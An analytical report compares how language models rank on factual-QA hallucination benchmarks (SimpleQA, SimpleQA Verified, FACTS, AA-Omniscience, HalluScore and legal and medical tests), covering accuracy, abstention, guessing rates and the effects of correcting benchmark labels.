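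The Spearman coefficient is 0.98 for accuracy, 0.92 for the attempt rate and 0.83 for the guessing rate. The abstention ranking reverses the attempt-rate ranking, so 0.92 applies to both. This agreement doesn't depend only on the two models that abstain heavily, because the coefficient for the other six is still 0.87.

This is weak evidence that accuracy rankings carry over better than abstention rankings, because the gap between the two coefficients depends on one near-tie. On FACTS, o4-mini beats Claude Sonnet 4 by 0.1 points. If Sonnet had come out just ahead, the accuracy coefficient would have been 0.93, practically the same as the one for abstention.

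Improvements also seem to carry over between tests. Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025) reports that accuracy on SimpleQA Verified rose from 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro, so the share of questions not answered correctly fell by 39%. On FACTS Parametric, that share fell by 36%.

This close agreement is less surprising given that the two tests share three authors, use nearly the same grading scheme and ask for obscure facts with short answers. Different models graded them, GPT-4.1 for SimpleQA Verified and Gemini 2.5 Pro for FACTS.

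Even though the ranking barely changes, some models behave quite differently from one test to another. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 mini have similar error rates on SimpleQA Verified, 21.4% and 23.1%. On FACTS, their error rates are about 35% and 16%, a twofold difference that a buyer relying on SimpleQA Verified alone would have missed. Sonnet answered somewhat more questions correctly on FACTS but was also much more likely to guess, while GPT-5 mini was less likely to.

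### SimpleQA Verified and AA-Omniscience

Far less data is available for the two benchmarks that would be most useful to compare. Haas and colleagues ran their 13 models with standard settings. Jackson and colleagues tested 36 models for the launch of AA-Omniscience but give numerical accuracy figures for only four and show the rest in charts. GPT-5 is the only model in both sets of figures, and it ran at high effort on AA-Omniscience, so no model has figures for both benchmarks with the same version and setting.

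Loosening the rule gives three near matches. The first is GPT-5, and the second is Claude Haiku 4.5, for which Epoch AI gives a share of declined questions but no matching accuracy. The third pairs Claude Opus 4 on SimpleQA Verified with its successor, Opus 4.1, on AA-Omniscience.

| Model | Accuracy, SQV | Accuracy, AA | Attempt rate, SQV | Attempt rate, AA | Guessing rate, SQV | Guessing rate, AA |
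|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (default; high effort) | 50.9% | 39% | 94.6% | 88% or more | 89% | 81% |
| Claude Opus (4; 4.1) | 19.2% | 36% | 35.5% | 67% or more | 20% | about 49% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | no figure | 16% | 18% | 42% | 18% or less | 26% |

Opus 4.1's guessing rate on AA-Omniscience is calculated from its accuracy and its Omniscience Index of 4.8. The attempt rates marked "or more" leave out partial answers, which Jackson and colleagues don't report by model. Haiku's right and wrong answers add up to 38% of the questions. The two lowest attempt rates of any model were 42% and 65%, so the 42% is almost certainly Haiku's.

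The three models rank in the same order on both tests by attempt rate and by guessing rate, so both rank correlations are 1, but three models are too few for this to be strong evidence. Only two models can be compared on accuracy, and with two models a rank correlation can only be 1 or −1.

Both Claude models attempt far more of the questions on AA-Omniscience than on SimpleQA Verified, even though the AA-Omniscience prompt encourages abstention. The change of version might explain this for Opus, but it can't for Haiku. For Haiku, the subject matter or phrasing of the questions must have had a stronger effect than the prompt.

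FACTS Parametric shares three models with the AA-Omniscience figures, although the settings may not match either. Claude 4.1 Opus has the lowest guessing rate on both, at 55% on FACTS and 49% on AA-Omniscience. Grok 4 guesses more than GPT-5 on FACTS (81% against 70%) but less on AA-Omniscience (64% against 81%).

Adding models to the comparison is also getting harder. In August 2026 Epoch AI began telling models to guess and retired its older scores, so its current SimpleQA Verified results no longer show which models would have abstained. Version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience dropped questions that had become too easy, and most scores fell.

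Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* compares 86 models' net scores on its public and private questions and finds an almost perfect correlation of 0.991. This is a correlation of scores, not ranks. It is also partly by design, since Jackson and colleagues chose the original public questions so that results on them would resemble results on the full set. Still, it suggests that large disagreements between benchmarks come from differences in their questions, prompts or graders, and not from models answering at random.

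### Adding a search engine

The other three FACTS tests give models information or a way to find it. In FACTS Search, every model can query the same search engine, and many of the 1,884 questions take several steps. One asks for the sum of the birth years of three boxers, whom the model must first identify. FACTS Grounding supplies a document and asks for a long answer based only on it. FACTS Multimodal asks about images.

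The next table gives Spearman coefficients between the closed-book test and the search test. The last column leaves out Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash because of how Google chose the search questions.

| Ranking by | All 15 models | Without the two Gemini 2.5 models |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| Attempt rate | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| Guessing rate | 0.69 | 0.80 |

In this comparison, the accuracy ranking changes greatly, while the abstention ranking mostly holds. The correlation between the accuracy rankings is 0.24, well below the value of about 0.52 at which chance becomes an unlikely explanation with 15 models. Gemini 2.5 Pro drops from 2nd to 13th in accuracy, GPT-5 mini rises from 14th to 7th, and Grok 4 Fast rises from last to 8th.

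One reason is that search supplies facts a model can't recall. Closed-book accuracy ranges from 15.7% to 76.4%, but accuracy with search ranges only from 60.0% to 83.8%. The remaining differences presumably depend on how well the models look things up and combine what they find. With the scores so close together, small differences also move a model several places.

The choice of questions explains part of Gemini's fall. Cheng and colleagues dropped every search question that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer from memory. For about a third of the set, they or their question writers also required that a Gemini model fail even with search. They didn't filter questions this way against any other company's models, so the test is harder for Gemini than for its rivals, much as SimpleQA is harder for GPT-4o. Removing the two Gemini 2.5 models doubles the accuracy coefficient, but it also raises the other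 two coefficients, and accuracy's remains far lower than both.

The suite's paper lists a search accuracy of 74.5% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet in one table and 69.8% in another. This report uses 69.8%. Using 74.5% instead changes the accuracy coefficient by less than 0.01.

The grounding test has no abstention score, so the comparison covers only accuracy. Its coefficient with the closed-book test is 0.28. o3 falls the most, from 4th on the closed-book test to 14th on the grounding test, which supplies a document. The coefficient between the search and grounding tests is 0.04, so their rankings are almost unrelated. The image test agrees better with the closed-book test, at 0.54, probably because it also relies on memory, for example to name the genus of a butterfly in a photograph.

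Google's overall measure, the FACTS Score, averages accuracy over all four tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranks second on it despite ranking third from last on the search test. Cheng and colleagues recommend looking at the four results separately for the most complete picture, and these correlations support that advice.

### Which ranking carries over better?

The hypothesis that accuracy rankings transfer better than abstention rankings holds only when both tests are closed-book, and even then the evidence is thin. In OpenAI's three small groups of models, the accuracy ranking stayed the same from SimpleQA to PersonQA, while the abstention ranking changed in two groups. For the eight models on SimpleQA Verified and FACTS, accuracy rankings agree slightly more than abstention rankings, but a change of 0.1 points could erase the difference. When one of the tests allows search, abstention rankings agree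 clearly more than accuracy rankings.

A plausible explanation is that accuracy depends on where a model gets its answers, while abstention depends on what it does when it has none. Two closed-book tests of obscure facts draw on the same memory, so models that are accurate on one tend to be accurate on the other. A search engine replaces much of that memory, but a model whose searches fail still has to decide whether to guess. In FACTS, GPT-5 mini and three Claude models abstain the most both with and without search. Closed-book abstention rates also range from 1.4% to 67.6%, a spread that makes it fairly easy for the cautious models to keep ranking highest for abstention.

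The data can't settle how closely the rankings agree. All 15 models in FACTS come from four companies, and models from the same company may well resemble each other, so there may be fewer than 15 independent cases. A proper test would run a few dozen models from many developers, with fixed settings, on two closed-book question sets, using the same prompt and grader for both. Both sets would need to be hard enough that models often abstain.

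A study that ranks models by abstention would also have to specify which kind of abstention it measures. HalluLens, the benchmark by Bang and colleagues, separates two kinds that most tests mix. One of its tasks asks short questions about Wikipedia articles. It assumes that any advanced model was trained on them, so an ideal model would answer every question. Another task asks about things that don't exist, such as an invented bookstore in Hong Kong, and an ideal model would decline every time. A model that abstained at the same high rate on both would look overcautious on the first task and excellent on the second.

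## Does correcting a benchmark's errors change the ranking?

When two benchmarks rank models differently, any difference between them could be the cause. SimpleQA and SimpleQA Verified allow a narrower comparison because Haas and colleagues built the second from the first and scored 13 models on both. The models' order hardly changed, but most of the revision had nothing to do with faulty answers, so this is weaker evidence than it seems about the effect of correcting them.

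### What a wrong reference answer does

If a reference answer gives the wrong year for a town's founding, the grader will mark the true year as incorrect. Some other wrong year would be marked incorrect either way, and "I don't know" still counts as not attempted. Faulty references therefore lower scores most for models that give many right answers, which are usually models that answer often.

The table applies this to two hypothetical models on 1,000 questions, 5% of which have wrong reference answers. It assumes that these errors are randomly distributed, so each model has 5% of its right answers marked wrong, and that neither model gives the same wrong answer as the reference.

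| | Frequent answerer, sound references | Frequent answerer, 5% faulty | Rare answerer, sound references | Rare answerer, 5% faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked right | 600 | 570 | 300 | 285 |
| Marked wrong | 380 | 410 | 100 | 115 |
| Abstained | 20 | 20 | 600 | 600 |
| Accuracy | 60.0% | 57.0% | 30.0% | 28.5% |
| F1 | 60.6% | 57.6% | 42.9% | 40.7% |
| Guessing rate | 95.0% | 95.3% | 14.3% | 16.1% |
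| Omniscience Index | 22 | 16 | 20 | 17 |

On the Omniscience Index, the frequent answerer leads the rare answerer 22 to 20 when all the references are correct but trails 16 to 17 when some are faulty. Each correct answer marked wrong because of a faulty reference lowers the score by two points, one for the lost right answer and one for the added error. If a share e of the references is faulty, a model's index falls by 2e times its accuracy, which is 6 points for the frequent answerer and 3 for the rare one.

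Random label errors don't change the number of attempts, so accuracy and F1 both fall by 5% of their value for every model, and the order cannot change. Such errors can reorder a leaderboard that subtracts points for wrong answers, but not Google's, which uses F1.

Real faults may not be random. If a wrong date is common on the web, the question writer and the model may both have picked it up, and models then earn credit for answering because the reference is wrong too. Faulty questions also look hard, because models that know the true answer fail them, so filtering a set for difficulty tends to keep them. If 3% of a pool is faulty, and a filter removes half of the sound questions but none of the faulty ones, the faulty share rises to almost 6%.

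### From 4,326 questions to 1,000

Google DeepMind's *Evals* lists incorrect labels, topical bias and redundant questions as the flaws that prompted the revision. Haas and colleagues addressed them in stages and recorded Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 after each stage.

| Stage | Questions left | Gemini 2.5 Pro, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 | 55.1% |
| One question per source | 3,095 | 54.3% |
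| Near-duplicates, by meaning | 2,871 | 54.4% |
| Near-duplicates, by wording | 2,664 | 54.4% |
| Publishers' restrictions | 1,855 | 55.0% |
| Balancing topics and answer types | 1,218 | 54.0% |
| Conflicting sources, non-numeric answers | 1,117 | 56.1% |
| Conflicting sources, numeric answers | 1,073 | 56.5% |
| Acceptable ranges for numbers | 1,073 | 58.4% |
| Final difficulty filter | 1,000 | 55.6% |

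Every SimpleQA question comes with at least two web pages as references. The team first made sure that no two questions shared a page, so that one question writer's favourite source could not dominate. They then searched for near-identical questions by comparing embeddings (numerical representations of a text's meaning) and then the words themselves. The original set had 119 questions about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities (2.75% of the set), eight about the codes of Indian transport offices and seven about episodes of *South Park*. A model that guesses wrong on all the municipality questions has an error rate 2.75 points higher than a model that abstains on all of them, even if their other answers are identical.

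The team next removed 809 questions, regardless of quality, because their references came from websites that use controls offered by Google, OpenAI or Anthropic to limit what AI developers do with their content. They then balanced the mix of questions. About a third of the original answers were dates and a quarter were people's names, so a model that was bad at dates would have scored lower than it should.

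The team had already removed 3,108 questions, 93% of the eventual total, before checking whether the answers were right. They then compared the original reference answers with what search-equipped models found. They removed 101 questions that were ambiguous or had more than one supported answer, corrected others where they could, and removed 44 more whose sources gave numbers that differed from the reference by more than 5%.

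For many of the remaining numeric questions, they added a range of acceptable answers. Counts up to 50 generally still had to be exact, while mid-sized quantities got a margin of about 1% and very large ones about 5%. The original grading marked 103 km as wrong for the length of the 1989 Cape Town Cycle Tour because the reference answer was 105 km. The new range is 103 to 107 km.

The last stage removed 73 questions that leading models had all answered correctly.

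### Cleaning and difficulty pull in opposite directions

Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 rose from 54.0% to 58.4% over the three cleaning stages, then fell to 55.6% after the difficulty filter. Comparing only the first and last scores, 55.1% and 55.6%, would miss these changes. The two scores are close partly by design, because cleaning had made the set easier and the team wanted to leave developers as much room for improvement as before.

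Gemini attempts nearly every question, so its F1 is close to its accuracy, and we can estimate its number of right answers at each stage from the table. It matched the reference on about 51 (35%) of the 145 questions removed for conflicting sources, compared with 56% of those that remained. If the removed questions were otherwise no harder, errors in 4% or 5% of the 1,218 references would produce a gap of about this size.

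Wei and colleagues estimated an error rate of 3% for the original SimpleQA. The earlier stages may have raised the rate because, among similar questions, the team preferred those that three leading models had all got wrong. Like any difficulty filter, this preference favours questions with faulty references.

The numeric ranges account for 1.9 of the 4.4 points gained. They removed no questions but changed about 20 of Gemini's answers from wrong to right. The new marking is partly fairer and partly just more lenient. On a question that asks for the exact number of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018, any answer from 2,006,000 to 2,217,157 now counts as correct.

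These stage-by-stage scores exist only for Gemini, so they can't show which stage changed the order of the models.

### The old and new rankings

Haas and colleagues report each model's F1 on the revised benchmark and its change from the original, so subtracting the change gives the original score. The same grader scored both versions.

| Model | SimpleQA F1 (rank) | SimpleQA Verified F1 (rank) | Change |
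|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.1% (1) | 55.6% (1) | +0.5 |
| GPT-5 | 50.5% (2) | 52.3% (2) | +1.8 |
| o3 | 50.0% (3) | 51.9% (3) | +1.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 40.9% (4) | 39.9% (4) | −1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 38.4% (5) | 34.9% (5) | −3.5* |
| DeepSeek R1 | 31.9% (7) | 33.3% (6) | +1.4 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 32.3% (6) | 28.3% (7) | −4.0* |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29.6% (8) | 28.2% (8) | −1.4 |
| GPT-5 mini | 23.5% (9) | 24.6% (9) | +1.1 |
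| o4-mini | 20.5% (11) | 23.4% (10) | +2.9* |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.1% (10) | 18.7% (11) | −4.4* |
| GPT-5 nano | 13.7% (12) | 14.4% (12) | +0.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 11.5% (13) | 11.1% (13) | −0.4 |

Only two of the 78 pairs of models change order, and both are neighbours in the ranking. DeepSeek R1 overtakes Claude Opus 4, and o4-mini overtakes Claude Sonnet 4. This gives a Kendall coefficient of 0.95 between the two rankings. Some of that agreement comes from shared questions, because the revision's 1,000 questions make up 23% of the original set.

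The asterisks mark the four changes that Haas and colleagues found statistically significant. GPT-4o and the two Claude models fell, and o4-mini rose.

Label repair is a poor explanation for the two swaps, even though in both a model that answers often overtakes one that usually abstains. Random label errors cannot reorder models by F1, and the other scores don't follow the same pattern. GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano also decline more than half of the questions, yet both gained slightly, while GPT-4o answers nearly everything and lost 3.5 points.

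The choice of hard questions is at least as plausible a cause. Haas and colleagues chose them partly based on which ones GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed, and the three models that fell significantly are GPT-4o and two newer Claude models.

Some models' relative scores also shifted a lot, despite the coefficient of 0.95. Claude Opus 4's lead over Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 2.7 points on the original to 0.1 on the revision, and Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini moved 7.3 points relative to each other. The ranking stayed mostly the same because the 13 models' scores ranged widely, from about 11% to 56%. Shifts of this size could easily change the order of models within five points of each other.

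### Abstention before and after

Haas and colleagues don't publish attempt rates for the original set. OpenAI's GPT-5 system card lists them for six of the 13 models, assuming that gpt-5-thinking and its mini and nano versions are the GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano that Google tested.

| Model | Abstained, SimpleQA | Abstained, SimpleQA Verified | Guessing rate, SimpleQA | Guessing rate, SimpleQA Verified |
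|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 58% | 57.8% | 35% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 52% | 59.6% | 33% | 27.9% |
| GPT-5 | 5% | 5.4% | 89% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4o | 4% | 3.0% | 93% | 95.4% |
| o4-mini | 1% | 3.5% | 99% | 95.5% |
| o3 | 0% | 0.7% | 100% | 98.6% |

Two neighbouring pairs swap places in the abstention ranking: GPT-5 nano with GPT-5 mini, and GPT-4o with o4-mini. This gives a Kendall coefficient of 0.73. The guessing-rate ranking stays the same, although GPT-4o and o4-mini are nearly tied on the revision. No model's guessing rate differs by more than about 5 points between the two versions.

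OpenAI ran one test and Google the other, each with its own settings, and those differences would more likely reduce the agreement than create it. So the revision probably had little effect on how often these models abstain. But all six models come from OpenAI. Two of them abstain on more than half of the questions and the other four hardly ever do, so the order between these two groups was never likely to change. The data don't include Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, for which a before-and-after comparison would be most interesting.

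### AA-Omniscience v1.1

Artificial Analysis revised AA-Omniscience in October 2026, mainly because many of its questions had become too easy. When the benchmark came out, all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly (Artificial Analysis, 2025). By September 2026, the best model scored 44 on the benchmark's index. Jackson and colleagues had planned for such updates, which are quick to make because an agent writes the questions and people only have to review and validate its work.

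According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the firm removed saturated questions and the 600 it had made public, updated ambiguous or wrong ones, and added new ones. The total fell from 6,000 to 3,000. The firm doesn't break the changes down by number, and it warns against comparing scores across the two versions.

Removing questions that every model answers correctly can't by itself reorder the models. Each model loses the same number of right answers, so the order by accuracy and by index stays the same. The guessing rate doesn't change, because its denominator never included those questions. Accuracy falls, and the gaps between models widen. If half of a set consists of such questions, removing them doubles every gap in accuracy. In practice, weak models probably miss some "saturated" questions, so they lose fewer right answers than strong models when those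 questions are removed.

Artificial Analysis attributes the lower scores of most models to this change in the questions, not to any decline in the models. The order at the top seems to have changed slightly, though. On the September leaderboard for the version that Jackson and colleagues introduced, GPT-6 Astra led with 44, one point ahead of Claude Fable 5.1. On v1.1, Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Fable 5.1 with 46. Carbon and Opus 5.5 are new, so their arrival isn't evidence about the revision's effect. But Astra is no longer in the top three, so if Artificial Analysis retested it, it no longer scores above Fable.

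A change of grader can't explain this, because Artificial Analysis (2026) had already switched graders in August. But the lead was only one point, so chance could have reversed it.

Fable 5.1's score rose from 43 to 46 while most models' scores fell, and its accuracy went from 67% to 68%. Removing questions that a model answers correctly can only lower its accuracy, so the increase in accuracy must come from one of the other changes or from chance.

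The three models with the lowest hallucination rates on the old version are all missing from the top three on v1.1. The old leaders were MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, at 1%, and two models from the G9v3 series at 12% and 13%. On v1.1, the leaders are Gemini 4 Argon at 4%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 11% and Command A+ at 14%. Each of the old leaders would rank ahead of Command A+ with its old rate, so each either had a higher rate on v1.1 or was not tested on it. Artificial Analysis charts old and new net scores together but gives no rank correlation between the versions, and the top three places are too few to estimate one.

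### Testing the labels alone

Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, has gone through a similar revision. Its organisers rejected any question that leading models could answer, a kind of filter that lets wrong reference answers through. A cleaned version, HLE-Diamond, has 1,000 questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge. Artificial Analysis has run both, but it used only text questions from the full exam, while 272 HLE-Diamond questions include an image. Comparing its scores would mix the effect of cleaning with the effect of adding images.

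A cleaner experiment would keep the questions and the models' responses fixed and grade the responses twice, once with the old references and once with the corrected ones. Any change in the ranking would then come from the references alone. SimpleQA's original questions and the revised set are both public, so a team would mostly need to save its models' responses. Reporting the Omniscience Index as well as F1 would be especially useful, because the index is the score on which wrong references can rank a model that answers often below a more cautious one.

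## Do rankings hold from one subject to another?

When a benchmark reports results by subject, readers can compare models on different questions under the same prompt, grader and settings. AA-Omniscience reports results for six professional fields, and the top model changes from field to field. But its field scores combine knowledge with abstention, so readers can't tell from them whether models also abstain more readily in some fields than in others. On SimpleQA, two Claude models did abstain at different rates by subject, declining a third of the history questions and well over half of the music questions.

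### Six professional fields

The original AA-Omniscience, launched in November 2025, has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and a combined field of science, engineering and mathematics. Jackson and colleagues wanted to test professional knowledge instead of trivia, so they chose fields that together account for 44% of US wages and in which precise facts matter. One example question asks which county contained the 79-acre farm in *Loveless v. Diehl*, an Arkansas case from 1963. Another asks which version of NumPy, a Python library, first accepted an empty list in a particular function.

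An agent running on GPT-5 wrote the questions from official documentation and other established publications, then revised or discarded the weak ones. It narrowed a vague question about remoteness of damage in contract law to a 2020 Privy Council case. It dropped a question about when the Python 3.13 documentation last changed, because the answer depends on knowing a particular page rather than on knowing Python. The team also tested the questions on models from many developers to check that the questions were hard enough. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-5's wording could favour models from its own family.

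The fields differ in how questions are written and graded as well as in subject matter. Law questions may refer to a specific section of a statute, while questions in other fields are not supposed to depend on a particular source. Version numbers must match exactly, so "1.5" is wrong if the reference answer is "1.5.0", but $100.2 million is acceptable for earnings of $100 million. A model that gives inexact version numbers would lose points in software engineering even if its answers were otherwise accurate.

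### The leader changes with the field

At launch, Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest Omniscience Index overall and led in law, software engineering and the humanities. GPT-5.1 led in business, and Grok 4 led in health and in science. Grok 4 Fast ranked seventh in science but only sixteenth of 36 overall. Jackson and colleagues conclude that people should choose a model by its results in the field where they need it.

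A change of leader from one field to another doesn't show that abstention changed, because a model can take the lead by knowing more or by guessing less. The index equals 100 × (A − g(1 − A)), where A is the model's accuracy and g is its guessing rate, both written as fractions.

Overall, Claude 4.1 Opus had an accuracy of 36% and a guessing rate that Jackson and colleagues put at 48%. Grok 4 had an accuracy of 39% and a guessing rate of 64%. If each model's guessing rate stayed the same across fields, Grok 4 would need to get a little over 42% right to overtake Claude in a field where Claude still got 36% right. Its lead in accuracy would therefore have to grow from 3 points to about 6. If each model's accuracy stayed the same instead, Grok 4's guessing rate would have to fall from 64% to about 55% for it to overtake Claude. Either change could explain why Grok 4 leads in health and in science,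 and we can't tell from the index alone which one happened.

The chart that compares the fields doesn't show how large the differences are either, because it colours each field on a separate scale, from green for the best model to red for the worst. If every model's index were 20 points lower in law than in health, the colours would look the same.

The results page for version 1.1 has the same limitation. Artificial Analysis charts accuracy and the hallucination rate only for the whole test, while it breaks down the net score by field and, within software engineering, by programming language. The firm must have the counts needed to chart the other two measures by field, because it needs them to calculate the net score. Outsiders can't easily use the public questions to get reliable rates by field. There were 600 at launch, or about 100 per field, which Jackson and colleagues consider too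 few.

### From trivia to professional knowledge

The subject changes more between SimpleQA Verified and AA-Omniscience, from topics such as television and sport to law and medicine, but the prompt and grader also change. By March 2026, Jackson and colleagues had published AA-Omniscience accuracy figures for far more models than at launch, including the eight tested on both SimpleQA Verified and FACTS.

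| Model | Accuracy, SimpleQA Verified | Accuracy, AA-Omniscience |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.3% | 39.0% |
| o3 | 51.6% | 38.4% |
| GPT-5 | 50.9% | 38.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 39.8% | 24.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.8% | 25.1% |
| o4-mini | 23.0% | 24.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 17.3% | 22.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.5% | 22.4% |

The AA-Omniscience figures for GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini are at medium reasoning effort, while those for o4-mini are at high effort. Reasoning effort can greatly affect accuracy, which for GPT-5 ranges from 28% with minimal reasoning to 41% at high effort.

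The Spearman coefficient between the two columns is 0.88, or 0.86 with the high-effort scores for GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini. For the same eight models, the coefficient between SimpleQA Verified and FACTS, which both test general knowledge, was 0.98. So the accuracy ranking carries over to professional subjects fairly well, but less well than from one general-knowledge test to another. Much of the agreement also comes from a single gap on AA-Omniscience, where Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and o3 score at least 13 points higher than the other five models, which are within 3 points of each other.

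GPT-4.1 falls the most relative to the other models. Its lead over Claude Sonnet 4 shrinks from 27 points to 2, though abstention may explain part of that. Sonnet declined to answer 66% of the SimpleQA Verified questions and may have attempted more of the professional ones, which would give it more chances to be right. Abstention is less likely to explain why GPT-4.1 loses its 12-point lead over Gemini 2.5 Flash, because both models attempted nearly every SimpleQA Verified question. GPT-4.1 is probably weaker in these fields than one would expect from its trivia score.

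### Claude on history and on music

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI ran SimpleQA on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and broke down their abstentions by topic. Both models declined history questions least often, at 33%. Opus declined about the same share of questions on geography and on film and television, and Sonnet declined slightly more. Opus declined 62% of music questions, and Sonnet declined 81%.

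Sonnet abstains at least as often as Opus on all of these subjects, so their ranking holds. The gap ranges from zero on history to 19 points on music, and both models' overall rates depend heavily on the mix of questions.

That mix can change the ranking when other models' abstention rates vary less by subject. Suppose a third model abstained on half of the questions in each subject. On a test with three history questions for every music question, Opus would abstain on 40%, Sonnet on 45% and the third model on 50%, so the third model would abstain the most. If the test instead had three music questions for every history question, and each model's rate on each subject stayed the same, Opus would abstain on 55% and Sonnet on 69%, so the third model would abstain the least.

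### Do refusals follow ignorance?

Rankings broadly hold from one subject to another. Nearly all the models in OpenAI's test, including its own, did worst on music and entertainment and relatively well on history. Claude declined to answer most often on music, perhaps because those questions ask for rarer facts.

Within music, the questions a model declines match the questions it can't answer much less closely. If they matched exactly, the model would get every question it attempted right. Opus was right on only 50% of the music questions it attempted, the best result of any model, and Sonnet on 25%. If these figures cover the same questions as the abstention rates, then of every 100 music questions, Opus gets 19 right and 19 wrong, and Sonnet gets about 5 right and 14 wrong. Sonnet has the lower guessing rate, 15% compared with 23%. But by the formula for the Omniscience Index, Opus scores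 0 on music and Sonnet −9.5. Declining every music question would also score 0, which equals Opus's score and is higher than Sonnet's.

Sonnet may be able to answer very few music questions correctly, in which case it should have declined even more. Or it may be able to answer a fair number but poorly distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, in which case it probably declined some questions it could have answered. To find out, someone would have to make Sonnet answer the questions it declined and count the correct answers.

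Some refusals had little to do with ignorance. When asked where the YouTuber Dhruv Rathee got married in 2021, Sonnet declined on privacy grounds, while Opus correctly named the Belvedere Palace. A benchmark with many questions about people's private lives could raise Sonnet's abstention rate for this reason alone. But on a question about Indian politics, Opus said it didn't have the date, while Sonnet correctly gave August 2018.

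The grader's labels are not entirely reliable either. Opus was asked for the title of the second video uploaded to YouTube and replied that it was difficult to identify. The grader counted this as a correct answer.

### Questions in Arabic

*HalluScore* (Alansari and Luqman, 2026) tested 17 models on 827 Arabic questions, and people labelled every response. It counts "I don't know" as no hallucination, so its hallucination rate is close to an error rate over all questions. It reports no abstention rate but gives separate results for questions about Arab culture, questions about history and questions that require reasoning.

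The order of the models changes little between these groups. The Spearman coefficient is 0.96 between culture and history, although the 151 questions that belong to both groups push it up, and 0.88 between culture and reasoning. Two Arabic models, Allam and Jais, rank four or five places higher on culture than on reasoning. But two other Arabic models, Fanar and Noon, are near the bottom on both, so specialising in Arabic doesn't guarantee a good result on Arab culture.

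It is harder to tell whether the language of the questions affects the ranking. On SimpleQA, o3 has an error rate of 51%, well below o4-mini's 79%, but on HalluScore, which is in Arabic, o3 hallucinates on 80% of the questions and o4-mini on only 46%. Language is just one possible reason for the reversal. Fewer than half of the HalluScore questions are plain factual ones, the prompt asks for brief answers, and Alansari and Luqman limited the length of the output, which might hurt a model that reasons at length. Rankings can also change between two Arabic tests. Allam did about as well as GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 on Alansari and Luqman's earlier test, AraHalluEval, but on HalluScore it hallucinated on 69% of the questions, compared with 41% for GPT-4o and 58% for DeepSeek R1. AA-Omniscience can't show whether language matters because all of its questions are in English.

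### Four types of model

Jackson and colleagues base their four types of model on the overall AA-Omniscience results. Claude 4.1 Opus, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 are high on both knowledge and reliability. Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 405B are lower on knowledge but relatively reliable, while GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and Gemini 2.5 Flash are higher on knowledge but guess too readily. The remaining models are low on both.

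Jackson and colleagues warn against assuming that these types generalise to other question sets. Even on the same benchmark, a model's type can become outdated as new models join the comparison. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning was among the ten most accurate models at launch. In Jackson and colleagues' March 2026 list, more than 40 entries were more accurate, although some of those were the same model at different settings.

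## What happens in medicine and law?

Models that often abstain on general questions may hardly ever abstain on legal ones, and models that answer almost every general question may abstain on medical ones. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024, are the clearest example.

| Test | What counts as no answer | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | Declining the question | 1% | 35% |
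| Legal problems in three cities | Replying that no law applies | 3.3% | 0.3% |
| Medical risk words | Giving no number | 93.5% | 30.9% |

Claude abstained far more than GPT-4o on the general questions in SimpleQA but less on the legal and medical tests. The SimpleQA row is calculated from the shares of right and wrong answers that OpenAI published with the benchmark. The legal row comes from *Place Matters* (Curran, Sporne and colleagues, 2025), and the medical row from *Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities* (Jackson, Andreadis and Ancker, 2025).

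The model versions match only approximately, because SimpleQA came out before the November 2024 version of GPT-4o used in the legal test. The tests also define abstention differently. AA-Omniscience avoids that problem by grading all fields the same way, but the scores that put Claude 4.1 Opus first in law and Grok 4 first in health combine abstention with knowledge.

### The same legal problem in three cities

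Curran and colleagues tested whether chatbots know one city's law better than another's. They took 100 problems from a Reddit forum for legal advice, 25 each on family, housing, employment, and crime and traffic, and removed anything that revealed the location. They then set each problem in Los Angeles, London and Sydney. One problem involved a tenant who was still waiting for a security deposit 45 days after moving out.

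The team prompted the models for an answer, a precise reference to a law and a summary of that law, and let them reply that no written law applied. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered each prompt ten times. The team graded only each model's most frequent response to each prompt, for a total of 900 graded responses.

Two lawyers looked up the cited provisions. They labelled a summary accurate if it matched the provision in all essential respects, a minor hallucination if it matched in most, and a major hallucination otherwise. They used a fourth label, "no law", for replies that no law applied. On the deposit question, a model correctly gave California's 21-day limit but cited the wrong subsection, which is a minor hallucination. Both lawyers labelled 201 of the responses, and their agreement was substantial (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.66).

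The study's hallucination rate is the share of all responses that contain a minor or major hallucination. The last column below uses only the responses that cited a law.

| Model | Accurate | Hallucinated | Of which major | "No law" | Hallucinated, when it cited a law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44.7% | 52.0% | 30.3% | 3.3% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 21.7% | 53.3% | 41.3% | 25.0% | 71.1% |
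| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 44.0% | 55.7% | 35.7% | 0.3% | 55.9% |

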